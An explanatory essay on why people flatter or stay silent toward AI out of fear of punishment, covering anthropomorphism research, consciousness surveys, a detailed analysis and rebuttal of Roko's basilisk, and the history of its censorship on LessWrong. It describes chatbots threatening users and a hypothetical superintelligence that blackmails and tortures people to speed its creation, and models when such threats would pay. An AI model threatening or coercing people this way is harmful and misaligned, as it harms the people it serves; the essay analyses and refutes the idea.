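# Basilisk-style fears about AI: why people placate powerful machines and how the fear spreads

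## What the fear consists of

Some people avoid criticising AI systems, flatter them or do what they ask because they fear that the system, or a more powerful later one, will otherwise punish them. In *I am scared of posting negative takes about Bing's AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Yitz described typing tweets critical of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and then deleting them, even though Yitz had never had access to the chatbot and disagreed with the worry. Psychologists call it acquiescence when someone acts on an intuition they have recognised as unreasonable.

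Basilisk-style fear is the fear that a present or future AI system will punish a person for opposing, insulting or failing to help it. The name comes from Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument that a future superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. People respond to the fear with placation, which means acting to please a feared agent or to avoid angering it. Placation includes staying silent, which is hard to study because a deleted draft leaves no trace unless its writer admits to it.

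The fear comes apart into four beliefs:

1. There is an agent, or there will be one: something that can notice, want and plan.
2. It can learn what I did.
3. It can hurt me.
4. Pleasing it will help.

People have no reason to placate something if they think it has no mind, can't find out what they did, or can't harm them. A landslide can kill, but people don't apologise to a hillside unless they think someone lives in it. Even a tyrant can't punish a muttered insult if nobody overhears it. A chatbot that can only produce text may call its user an enemy, but the user can close the window.

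Frightened people tend to take for granted that pleasing the agent will help, so this belief is easy to overlook. It assumes that how the agent treats someone depends on what that person does. Nobody would have a reason to be nice to an AI that was going to kill everyone. A commenter under Yitz's post offered this point as comfort, saying that critics are not going to "die extra hard compared to everybody else". Someone who expects that kind of AI may be terrified, and may campaign against it or despair, but flattery would be a strange response.

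A person can act on the four beliefs without being confident in any of them. Suppose someone gives a one in ten chance that there is such an agent, one in ten that it finds out, one in ten that it is then able and willing to do harm, and one in ten that placation makes the difference. Together, these give a one in ten thousand chance. Deleting a tweet takes almost no effort, so it seems worthwhile if the imagined punishment is more than ten thousand times as bad as losing the tweet. This is why people who say they don't believe in the threat can still act on it, and why showing that one of the beliefs is improbable often fails to reassure them. The case for placation fails only if one of the probabilities is zero or placation is no longer a small sacrifice.

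### Other reasons for the same behaviour

A polite message to a chatbot is poor evidence of fear, because the most ordinary explanation is courtesy. People who say "please" to colleagues and shop assistants all day keep saying it when they type, and stopping would take some effort.

Pity can also lead people to defend an AI. One commenter under Yitz's post thought that many users of Bing's chatbot were becoming attached to something that would be in an awful predicament if it were a person. The commenter said it asked for protection and called people heroes when they offered it. A user moved by that might well attack the journalists who criticised the chatbot. To others, this looks like siding with a feared power, but the user may feel only sympathy, or something closer to love.

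Moral concern requires less emotion. A person can think that a machine might have interests that count and decide to treat it decently in case it does. *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* leaves room for this concern, saying that today's systems are probably not conscious but that nobody can rule it out with certainty. Another motive is the wish for better answers. Someone who believes that politeness improves a chatbot's answers will be polite for the same reason that they word a search query carefully, whether or not the belief is true.

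One way to separate these motives is to ask what would make the behaviour stop. A frightened person who became convinced that no machine would ever find out what they wrote should stop holding back. Courtesy, pity and moral concern should stay roughly the same. A user who is polite to get better answers will stop on learning that politeness doesn't improve them. A commenter under Yitz's post explicitly separated moral concern from fear, refusing to abuse conscious entities "whether they can retaliate or not" and rejecting, on principle, the idea of appeasing a system because it might retaliate. In practice motives mix, and people are not always good judges of their own. Without evidence about the four beliefs, a report of polite or deferential behaviour shows only that the behaviour happened.

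### What a chatbot can know and keep

How well these beliefs fit a chatbot depends on how chatbots work. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot, is a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Its developers collect enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, as training data. They have the program guess how each passage continues and adjust the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After many rounds, the program can continue almost any text plausibly. Further training, on sample conversations and ratings of the program's answers, narrows its output to the voice of one character, or persona, usually a helpful assistant. The persona can stay stable for a long time, but it can also slip, because the training data contain many other characters, including wounded and vengeful machines from fiction.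 A chatbot's threat is therefore weak evidence that it plans to carry the threat out. The threat is still some evidence of danger when the model also controls tools, such as an email account, because a harmful action does the same damage even if the model is only continuing a story.

An ordinary conversation does not change the model's numbers. The model receives the conversation so far as input each time it produces a reply, and it keeps nothing when the conversation ends. The company that runs it, however, can store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, connect the model to a search engine, and put old transcripts into the training data of the next model. Users can also build a memory themselves. According to another comment under Yitz's post, people who were upset that Bing's chatbot forgot them published logs of their conversations with recognisable keywords, so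 that the chatbot could look them up and continue where it had left off. So "it can learn what I did" may be false of a model in a fresh conversation, true of the same model with web search switched on, and true in a looser sense of a model trained next year on a web that includes the post.

### Why people see minds in machines

People come to believe there is an agent at all more easily than those mechanics would suggest. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that three factors affect when people anthropomorphise, or credit nonhuman things with human characteristics, intentions or emotions. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply. The second is the need to understand and predict what the thing will do. The third is the desire for social contact, which is stronger in people who lack connection to others.

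The way a chatbot is built almost guarantees that people will draw on their knowledge of humans to understand it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on robots, lists voice, gestures and a human shape among the cues that lead people to reason from their own case. A chatbot may have no body, but it uses fluent first-person language, which until recently only people produced.

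The need to predict matters most for fear. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* summarises the theory that people are more likely to explain a thing by human intentions when it is uncertain or hard to interpret. The robotics paper adds that anxiety about this uncertainty goes with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise. This could create a loop in which a system's erratic behaviour makes its user uneasy, the unease encourages the user to look for intentions, and seeing intentions gives the user more reason to be uneasy. Nobody appears to have tested the whole loop on chatbots, so it is a conjecture, though a fairly natural one.

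Loneliness probably explains affection for chatbots better than fear of them, and that explanation may apply to few users. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

Some researchers look for an evolutionary cause. *Religion and Morality* sets out the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie's argument that mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was worse for human ancestors than the reverse. If being caught is a hundred times as bad as running needlessly, then running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above about one in a hundred, and an animal that follows this rule will often run when there is no predator. The psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hyperactive agency detection device and used it to help explain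 belief in gods and spirits. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* extends the idea to language models.

The arithmetic correctly shows that running is wise even when a predator is unlikely. People usually conclude more than that, but the arithmetic doesn't show that the runner must come to see or believe in a predator. A creature could estimate the danger accurately and still act cautiously.

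The evidence is also mixed. Supporters point out that viewers of a famous animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel attribute intentions to moving geometric shapes. *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* counts this as strong support. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites an experiment in which people reported letters or faces in pure visual noise more than a third of the time. But the researchers had suggested that letters or faces might be there, so the result could be explained just as well by people seeing what they have been led to expect.

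*I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026) tested the two explanations against each other. Its 74 participants watched short animations of white dots and judged whether the dots formed a walking person or a scrambled version of one, with varying numbers of stray dots as noise. Half of the animations contained a walker, but the experimenters told one group that 75% did and the other that 25% did. The group that expected more walkers said "yes" more readily, and the gap was widest where the noise was heaviest. More noise led to fewer "yes" answers overall, whereas a built-in bias towards seeing agents in unclear scenes should have led to more. Belief in the supernatural did not by itself predict participants' readiness to see a walker.

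This is one small laboratory study about dots, and the effect of expectation vanished among the 26 participants who had guessed its purpose early. But it is consistent with earlier criticism of the hyperactive device, which Szymanek and colleagues review. On the expectation account, what a person has already heard about AI may largely shape how they interpret something ambiguous and sinister from a chatbot.

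People judge minds along two dimensions, experience and agency, according to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The study collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people through a website. Respondents compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, they compared all 78 possible pairs on one question, such as which character was more able to feel pain. The surveys covered 18 mental capacities in total, and a factor analysis (a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind many ratings) reduced these to the two dimensions. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, rage and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and the recognition of emotion.

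Agency and experience were linked to different moral reactions. How much respondents thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and 0.22 with its experience. How painful they would find it to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with its experience and 0.26 with its agency. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience.

Fear and pity can therefore rest on different perceptions of the same machine. To punish, a machine needs agency, including the ability to remember, plan and find things out, but it does not need to feel anything. Pity and moral concern depend on perceived experience. The imagined superintelligence of Roko's basilisk has roughly the profile that respondents gave God, while a chatbot that sounds hurt and then makes threats can seem to have both agency and experience. The link to fear is inferred, because Gray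 and colleagues asked who deserves punishment, not who is likely to inflict it. The sample was also self-selected, the correlations cover only 13 characters, and experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 8% for agency.

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) called the two-part scheme of experience and agency premature. According to the abstract reprinted by MindBlog (2017), their four studies found three clusters of capacities, which they named body, heart and mind, each with elements of both experience and agency. A machine's ability to plan is still conceptually distinct from its ability to suffer, but it is less certain that ordinary people separate the two so neatly.

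### How many people think that a chatbot is conscious

Headline figures for how many people think AI is conscious vary widely, mostly because the questions differ. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reported that two-thirds of people surveyed thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. But the median rating in that study, by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, was 16 on a scale from 0 to 100, according to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), so most of those two-thirds attributed rather little consciousness to the tools.

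A Collective Intelligence Project survey across more than 70 countries found that 36.3% of people had felt that an AI "truly understood" their emotions or seemed conscious. The project's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* treats this as people attributing consciousness to AI, but the question combines two experiences, and a person can feel understood by something without thinking it is conscious. A more telling result is that 58.3% found adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, convincing, while 36.5% said the same of statements of empathy. An AI's claims about itself seem to persuade few people. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* describes an experiment in which an AI told participants outright that it was sentient. They tended to think it was pretending, and their average rating of its sentience rose only from 9.5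 to 15.1.

The best recent sample comes from *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), which surveyed 1,099 American adults in November and December 2024, matched to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Of these, 17% said sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% said they do not and 38% were not sure. In a parallel sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, an online platform that many psychologists use to recruit participants, 11% said yes and 25% were not sure. The Prolific participants had more experience with AI, which may partly explain the difference, but the measured differences in background did not reliably account for the gaps in attitude between the two samples.

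*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that a person can say that a chatbot is conscious, or that "it cares", without believing it, and that researchers have tended to take such statements at face value. The surveys also asked mainly about feeling and consciousness, but to punish people, an AI would need memory, plans and a way to reach them. None of the figures shows how many people expect an AI to hold their words against them. If people can fear a punishment they think is unlikely, the 38% who were unsure may be as relevant as the 17% who said yes, but a person can be unsure whether any machine can feel without being worried enough to delete a tweet.

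## Roko's basilisk: the argument and why it fails

People can fear Roko's basilisk without believing that any existing machine has a mind. The argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, which by definition could plan, find things out and hurt people. Roko still had to explain why such an AI would care what people did before it existed, and why helping it would keep them safe.

Roko, then a prolific writer on LessWrong, posted the argument on 23 July 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, deleted the post within hours. Its central passages survive in *Roko’s basilisk*, a page on LessWrong's own wiki, and in a longer and less friendly article on RationalWiki, *Roko's basilisk*. The argument goes like this:

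1. Humanity succeeds in building a benevolent superintelligence. Roko had in mind Yudkowsky's proposal of an AI that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.
2. Delay is terribly costly. About 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could save many of them, so it would be much better for it to arrive sooner.
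3. Some people who live before the AI know this. They could bring its arrival forward by donating money, but they don't give everything they can spare.
4. They would give more if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back. An AI that simply adds up lives might therefore accept the suffering of a few as the price of arriving earlier.
5. So the AI makes a precommitment to punish them, which means a decision fixed in advance that holds when the moment comes. People who never knew about the problem are safe, because the threat couldn't have influenced them.
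6. Many of the people who held back may be dead by then. The AI simulates copies of them, first to work out how they would behave and then to punish the copies for it.
7. The AI sends no message into the past. The threat reaches people only because they think about the AI and predict what it will do.

This is acausal blackmail, a supposed threat that works because the victim predicts what the threatener would do, without any communication between them. Because the threat depends on that prediction, reading Roko's argument supposedly puts the reader in danger, so it is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko thought the AI would be even more likely to punish people who had already worried about the punishment.

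Roko opposed building an AI that would threaten people with torture, as Rob Bensinger pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), although people often retell his argument as a demand for donations. When a commenter objected that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute that hoped to build the AI, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the AI's designers to choose a goal that would rule out such threats.

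Although Roko opposed building the AI, he also looked for a cheap way to satisfy it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one. Roko proposed buying a ticket with a firm intention to donate the winnings, which would count as having helped. When a commenter asked whether he was doing this, he answered "sure".

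### Newcomb's problem

An AI that reasons only about causes and effects has no reason to punish people for the past. Roko tried to overcome this problem with ideas from decision theory, the study of rational choice.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A being called Omega, which predicts people almost perfectly, offers a player two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Omega has already made its prediction and filled the boxes.

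Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best result. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the boxes, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet players who reason this way nearly always find the opaque box empty. If Omega is right with probability p, players who take one box receive p × $1,000,000 on average, while players who take both receive $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Players who take one box therefore average more when Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time.

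Yudkowsky proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory. Omega makes its prediction by reproducing the player's reasoning, so under this theory the player should choose as if the choice determines both what they do and what Omega predicted. The player should therefore take only the opaque box. The theory was unfinished when Roko used it, and even Yudkowsky's long paper about it postponed the formal version, according to RationalWiki.

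The LessWrong wiki explains Roko's use of the theory with two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob is an AI that will exist later than Alice, but she has somehow read his entire program. Suppose the program makes Bob reward Alice if she left him money and harm her if she didn't. Knowing this before Bob exists gives her a reason to pay. If Bob reasons causally, he won't punish her once he exists, because her choice is over and punishing her would be a waste. Alice can see this in his program too, so she can ignore the threat. If Bob reasons timelessly, he may carry it out, because Alice's prediction and his own decision both follow from the same program.

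Roko's argument reverses the roles in Newcomb's problem, where a vastly superior being called Omega predicts a human's choice. The human now has to predict the AI's choice.

### Pascal's wager and an AI that punishes helpers

Many people have compared the argument to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, reasoned that people should live as if God exists, because any finite sacrifice is trivial compared with an infinite reward or punishment.

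Infinite stakes raise technical problems, so philosophers also discuss a finite version, Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger threatens an astronomical punishment unless the victim hands over something small. The victim thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the huge penalty multiplied by its tiny probability still outweighs what the mugger wants. In the paper's example, someone threatens an AI that values only paperclips by saying they will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real is enough to make the AI comply.

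Unlike the mugger, Roko's AI never speaks, and it demands all of a person's spare income. Roko also didn't think the danger was vanishingly unlikely. A few months later, when he wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, he put the probability of harm at about one in 500.

RationalWiki objects that the argument depends on a long chain of doubtful assumptions. But as with Yitz's deleted tweets, a low probability isn't enough to refute the argument, because a believer can always offset it by imagining a worse punishment.

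A better answer is to consider the other AIs that might exist. Suppose that helping the AI means giving away $100,000, that its punishment for refusing is as bad as losing a quadrillion dollars (10^15), and that the chance of such an AI is one in a billion. The expected punishment for refusing is then equivalent to losing $1 million, ten times the cost of helping. But if a second AI is equally likely and would punish everyone who helped the first just as severely, helping carries the same expected punishment as refusing.

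| Expected loss | Obey | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Money given away | $100,000 | $0 |
| Punishment by the AI that punishes refusers | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **Total with that AI alone** | **$100,000** | **$1,000,000** |
| Punishment by the AI that punishes helpers | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Total with both AIs** | **$1,100,000** | **$1,000,000** |

With both AIs in the calculation, the punishments cancel out and obeying wastes $100,000. This is the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which is that some other god might punish exactly the people who faked belief for the reward. According to RationalWiki, Roko said in 2020 that his argument fails for the same reason.

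It's easy to imagine AIs that would punish helpers. One might hate its own existence, like the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", and blame the people who built it. Another might want to deter people from serving its rivals. RationalWiki also suggests that Roko's AI could never be sure that it wasn't inside a simulation, run by a stronger AI to see whether it would torture people. Roko's AI would then face the same kind of threat it poses to people, but the stronger AI is also hypothetical, so its threat deserves no more weight than the original.

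The cancellation depends on the two AIs being about equally likely, and a believer can deny that they are. One LessWrong user who takes the threat seriously denies it in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post that tries to answer each objection. The user argues that Pascal's mugger could be threatening anything from anywhere, whereas this AI would be built on the same planet as its victims, perhaps within a few decades, by people who might have heard the argument. The user also expects rival AIs that make conflicting threats to find a way to cooperate.

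This reply shows that the probabilities need not be equal, but unequal probabilities alone don't justify obeying. In the example above, obeying makes sense only if the AI that punishes refusers is more likely than the one that punishes helpers by at least one in ten billion, which is a tenth of the probability that the example gives to either AI. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell two such guesses apart. A worse punishment would shrink the required margin, but people would still not know which AI is more likely. Cooperating AIs might also agree not to threaten anyone. Without some reason to think that obeying is safer, a person can be sure only of what they would give up by doing so.

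Everyday versions of the fear have the same gap. Someone who deletes a critical tweet in case a future AI resents it has considered one possible AI but not the ones that would prefer honest critics.

### Why punish anyone afterwards?

Commenters on LessWrong immediately raised the most obvious objection, which is that the AI must already exist before it can punish anyone. Torturing people at that point would use up resources and couldn't make the AI have been created any sooner.

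Human punishment usually serves some later purpose. Jailing a thief may deter the next one, and a gang that hurts someone who didn't pay warns its other victims. Roko's AI wants to influence its own creation, which happens only once and would already be over by the time the AI could punish anyone.

Defenders of the argument reply that this objection assumes causal decision theory. An agent has good reason to be one that keeps its promises even when it no longer gains by doing so, because others will then trust it and trade with it. The LessWrong wiki concedes that an agent able to bind itself to such a promise can also bind itself to a threat that it would be worse off for carrying out. On the standard view of the prisoner's dilemma, two rational agents betray each other even though both would do better by cooperating. Yudkowsky also accepted that most challenges to that view implicitly challenge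 the objection.

The resources needed for punishment don't rule it out either, since a superintelligence might need very few to torture people. *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans* proposes that it could use even fewer by carrying out the threat in only a small, random selection of the possible worlds in which it exists.

These replies show only that an AI could be built to punish people after the fact, not that one would be. Another LessWrong user, Tailcalled, argued that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to become good at deals that begin in its future, but that this reason doesn't extend to deals that began before it was making decisions. So an ordinary AI wouldn't be expected to turn itself into a basilisk, and somebody would have to give it that kind of reasoning from the start.

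Roko's original version has a further problem, because its AI is supposed to be benevolent. Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it exist at about zero, and said that if he expected a design to do so, he would build a different one. Roko's defence was that the punishment would be unjust but utilitarian, since torturing a few people might save many more. That defence depends on the punishment saving lives, so it faces the same difficulty as the original argument.

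*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replaces the benevolent AI with one that only wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. This avoids the contradiction, but it also makes the 150,000 daily deaths irrelevant, and those deaths made the motive of Roko's AI seem respectable.

### Whether a human can do Omega's job

Alice could be blackmailed because she had read Bob's program. Nobody has read a superintelligence's program, because no superintelligence exists, and Yudkowsky considered this a major obstacle to the basilisk's blackmail. In a 2014 Reddit comment, he said that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

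He also pointed out that the AI would have an incentive to cheat. It wants people to believe in the threat and help, but once they have helped or failed to, it would do best not to bother punishing anyone. To rule this out, the victim would need very detailed knowledge of how the AI makes decisions.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* gives the ingenious reply that a person needs to understand only the part of a superintelligent mind that decides whether to torture people. The reasoning in that part might be as simple as Roko's argument, and if the human and the AI both follow it, the human has predicted the AI correctly.

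People can sometimes predict a decision without understanding everything behind it. I can be confident that a chess program will take my undefended queen without knowing how it evaluates positions, because I know it is built to win and I may have watched it play. But the only evidence that the AI would follow Roko's reasoning is that some humans have. The AI might consider the same reasoning and reject it because of something no human has thought of.

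The prediction also has to depend on what the AI will actually do. In Newcomb's problem, the player has a reason to take one box because Omega would have foreseen a decision to take two. But someone who read Roko's post in 2010 and lay awake worrying would have done so whether or not the future AI was going to torture people, because the fear came from the post. The AI therefore gains nothing by carrying out the threat. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it holds even if we accept Roko's timeless decision theory.

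Yudkowsky concluded in 2014 that, as far as he knew, the basilisk does not work and "nobody has actually been bitten by it". He added that he knew of other obstacles but was withholding them in case his reasoning had a flaw that someone could exploit. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* treats this as suspicious, because he might have been trying to reassure people. But unpublished arguments can't support either side, and the ones he published are strong enough without them.

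### Copies of the dead

Roko's argument needed simulated copies because the AI might arrive after its victims had died. Whether anyone should fear what happens to a copy depends on what makes someone the same person. RationalWiki attributes to Yudkowsky the view that a person is a pattern of information, so a second instance of the pattern is the same person. Someone who rejects this view has no selfish reason to fear the torture of a copy, and the AI then has no reason to carry it out. Even someone who accepts it might object that the copy stops being the same person once its experiences differ so much from the original's. An accurate copy would also require an immense amount of information about the dead person, most of which no longer exists.

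The threat can survive these objections because decent people don't want anyone tortured, even if the victim is someone else. LessWrong user Mitchell Porter illustrated acausal blackmail with an AI named Egbert that will torture puppies unless a man in New York buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley.

Stuart Armstrong had already published another argument on LessWrong in February 2010, but Roko didn't use it. If a copy feels exactly as the original does, a person can't be sure which one they are, so they may be the one who would be punished.

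The simplest way to repair the argument is to leave out the copies. If a superintelligence arrives within a few decades, many people who read about the basilisk will still be alive, and much of what they wrote online will still exist. The dispute about identity matters a great deal to Roko's original argument, but a believer who expects superintelligence soon doesn't need to settle it.

### Refusing in advance

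Blackmailers threaten people because threats sometimes work. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky recommended accepting acausal bargains that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. If someone precommits firmly enough to ignoring blackmail, an AI that foresees this has nothing to gain from threatening them.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which develops a successor to timeless decision theory, gives the example of an agent called Fiona and a blackmailer who wants $1,000. The blackmailer can work out how Fiona would respond to a blackmail letter. Fiona reasons that a policy of paying would lose her $1,000, whereas the blackmailer would foresee a policy of refusing and never write to her. She would therefore refuse even with the letter in her hand, although at that point refusing looks like the worse choice.

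Refusing Roko's AI is easier in one respect than refusing an ordinary blackmailer, because the person only has to carry on with life as before. No one sends a letter or sets a deadline, and the supposed punishment comes long after the decision.

People who are already frightened tend to worry that they have missed their chance to precommit. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* addresses readers who learned about precommitment only after they had begun to take the threat seriously, and its author doubts that they can still escape. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a similar situation, which it calls retro blackmail. A researcher uses a copy of an AI's original program to predict whether blackmail would work. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the copy but before the researcher decides whether to blackmail it. Rewriting itself can still be worthwhile, even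 though it can't alter the researcher's copy, because the copy will make the same choice about whether to rewrite itself.

So it matters less than it seems when a human decides to refuse blackmail. An AI that could predict someone well enough to blackmail them would also predict that they would later read about precommitment and decide to refuse. RationalWiki argues that if the AI's simulation of a person can't predict this refusal, the simulation isn't accurate enough to be useful for blackmail, or to count as that person when the AI punishes it.

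A refusal doesn't have to be absolute to work. In a different context, Yudkowsky described two people who get $10 only if they agree on how to split it. If $5 each is fair and the other person demands $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average by demanding $6, and would do better to ask for a fair share.

None of this is a proof. According to the LessWrong wiki, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail. Nor has anyone shown that an agent following a theory such as timeless decision theory would give in to blackmail. People don't have to follow a decision theory in any case, and someone who concludes that a theory requires them to obey an imaginary torturer can reasonably decide that the theory is flawed.

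### When threats pay

Committing in advance to refuse blackmail protects a person from a blackmailer who can predict the refusal. A blackmailer who can't tell people apart has to threaten everybody, so whether the threat is worth making depends on how many people give in.

Suppose that a share q of the people threatened will yield, and that each of them is worth B to the AI. The others refuse, and punishing each of them costs the AI C. The threat pays on average when

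qB > (1 − q)C,

which is the same as q > C/(B + C). If B is 100 and C is 1, then q has to be greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. If 5% of people yield, the AI gains 5 and spends 0.95 for every person it threatens, leaving a profit of 4.05.

Most people's good sense may therefore not be enough to defeat the threat. Even if ninety-eight people in a hundred refuse, the threat will still benefit whoever makes it and harm the ninety-eight. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* makes a similar point, noting how many people remain disturbed by the basilisk despite the arguments against it. It suggests that some of them will act on their fear, and that no individual can escape by claiming to be different.

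But the low threshold depends on several assumptions that fit Roko's AI badly. One is that the AI gains a hundred times as much from a person who yields as it loses by carrying out a punishment. The novelist Charles Stross points out that if a superintelligence emerges from a long series of self-improving AIs, any one person living today will have contributed only very indirectly to its creation. If that reduces the gain, B, to 1, more than half of the people threatened have to yield.

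The formula also assumes that people who refuse do nothing else. A threat of torture would probably turn some of them into opponents, like the mob with pitchforks that Roko said he would join. If 5% give in and another 5% each set the AI back by 100, the gain and the damage cancel out, and the AI ends up worse off because it still has to carry out the punishments.

Most importantly, the formula credits the threat with everyone who yields. Some people would yield out of fear even if the AI had no intention of punishing anyone. If their share is q₀, then carrying out the threat pays only when

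(q − q₀)B > (1 − q)C.

With the original numbers and 5% of people yielding, the AI's willingness to punish has to account for at least 0.95 percentage points of that 5%. But people who lived before the AI existed couldn't find out whether it would punish anyone, so q and q₀ should be practically the same. The AI would lose 0.95 per person by punishing and gain nothing. A blackmailer who is alive at the same time as the victims can solve this problem by hurting someone where the others can see it, but Roko's AI can't do this for people who died before it existed.

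## How a deleted forum post became widely known

Most people who discussed Roko's argument on LessWrong rejected it, and the forum's users usually vote down and forget posts like his. Yet a commenter on Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* pointed out that many people who have never heard of the forum now know about the basilisk. This is largely because of how Yudkowsky tried to stop it from spreading.

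### The deletion

In the summer of 2010, Roko was an intern at Yudkowsky's research organisation, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The day before his famous post, he published another about guilt. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the earlier post asked how people who thought the institute's work mattered more than anything else could give it everything without neglecting the people they loved. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over their donations. So when Roko wrote about an AI that punishes ungenerous donors, some of his readers already worried that they weren't giving enough.

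Roko also mentioned that one person at the institute, who wanted to stay anonymous, was worried enough by the idea to have "terrible nightmares".

Yudkowsky quoted this in his reply and said he didn't usually talk the way he was about to. He then wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and continued in capital letters. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thoughts could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid creating that motive. It is easy to miss among the capital letters that he also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about these blackmailers knew enough detail for it to matter, and that he wasn't sure he did either.

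Within four hours the moderator had deleted the post and all the comments. His notice said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which would justify removing it even if everything in it was false. Roko had mentioned one person, so the moderator was the first to report several victims. Roko then deleted everything else he had written on LessWrong and left.

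### Five years of not discussing it

The ban lasted until October 2015. For some months, users called Roko's text "the Forbidden Post". One of them had already compared it to "BLIT", a 1988 story by David Langford about an image called a basilisk that destroys the minds of people who look at it. Another user came up with the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

The moderators removed refutations along with the argument. RationalWiki describes the deleted discussions as generally full of counterarguments, so people who were already frightened lost much of what might have helped them.

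The ban led to real blackmail. A user who objected to the censorship threatened to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time the moderators deleted a post. The user would do this by emailing right-wing bloggers, which might help a harmful regulation pass. People on LessWrong took the threat seriously. Yudkowsky refused to give in, as he had told everyone to do with imaginary blackmailers.

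A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor had concluded from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong's users thought knowing the idea made it more likely to come true, and told readers, "Yes they really do believe that." The users couldn't correct this on their own forum. RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years, according to the LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk*.

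Its editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought it was an attempt to promote Yudkowsky's project. Bensinger complains that they called the basilisk "an argument used" to get people to donate, without citing anyone who had used it that way, and that other websites repeated the claim.

This is a well-known example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. But it is weak evidence that censorship usually fails. Another commenter under Bensinger's article pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works. The commenter's example was a bot that removed every post about Tesla from Reddit's technology forum for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky, by contrast, shouted at a prominent user about a terrible danger in front of people who had already read the post, and his moderators then left pages full of "comment deleted"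 markers.

Warning people that an idea is dangerous to know gives them a good reason to look it up. The LessWrong wiki compares the basilisk to links to shocking websites, which people follow out of curiosity and send to each other as pranks. A post on the community site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), included a mock warning that anyone new to the idea might now be in danger of eternal torture. People who don't believe in the basilisk can enjoy telling this joke, which introduces others to the threat.

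### Whether a bad argument can be an information hazard

Yudkowsky justified the ban by calling the basilisk a potential information hazard. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, defined it as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Instructions for making a dangerous virus are one example. Roko's argument fails, so it isn't an information hazard by this definition, even if it harms people who read it.

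Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but he feared that some unknown variant might be. He saw no possible benefit in exposing people to such ideas, so even a small risk was reason enough to delete the post. He was also outraged that Roko, who thought the idea could get its readers tortured, had published it anyway. He admitted that yelling at Roko was foolish, and he has called removing the post "a huge mistake".

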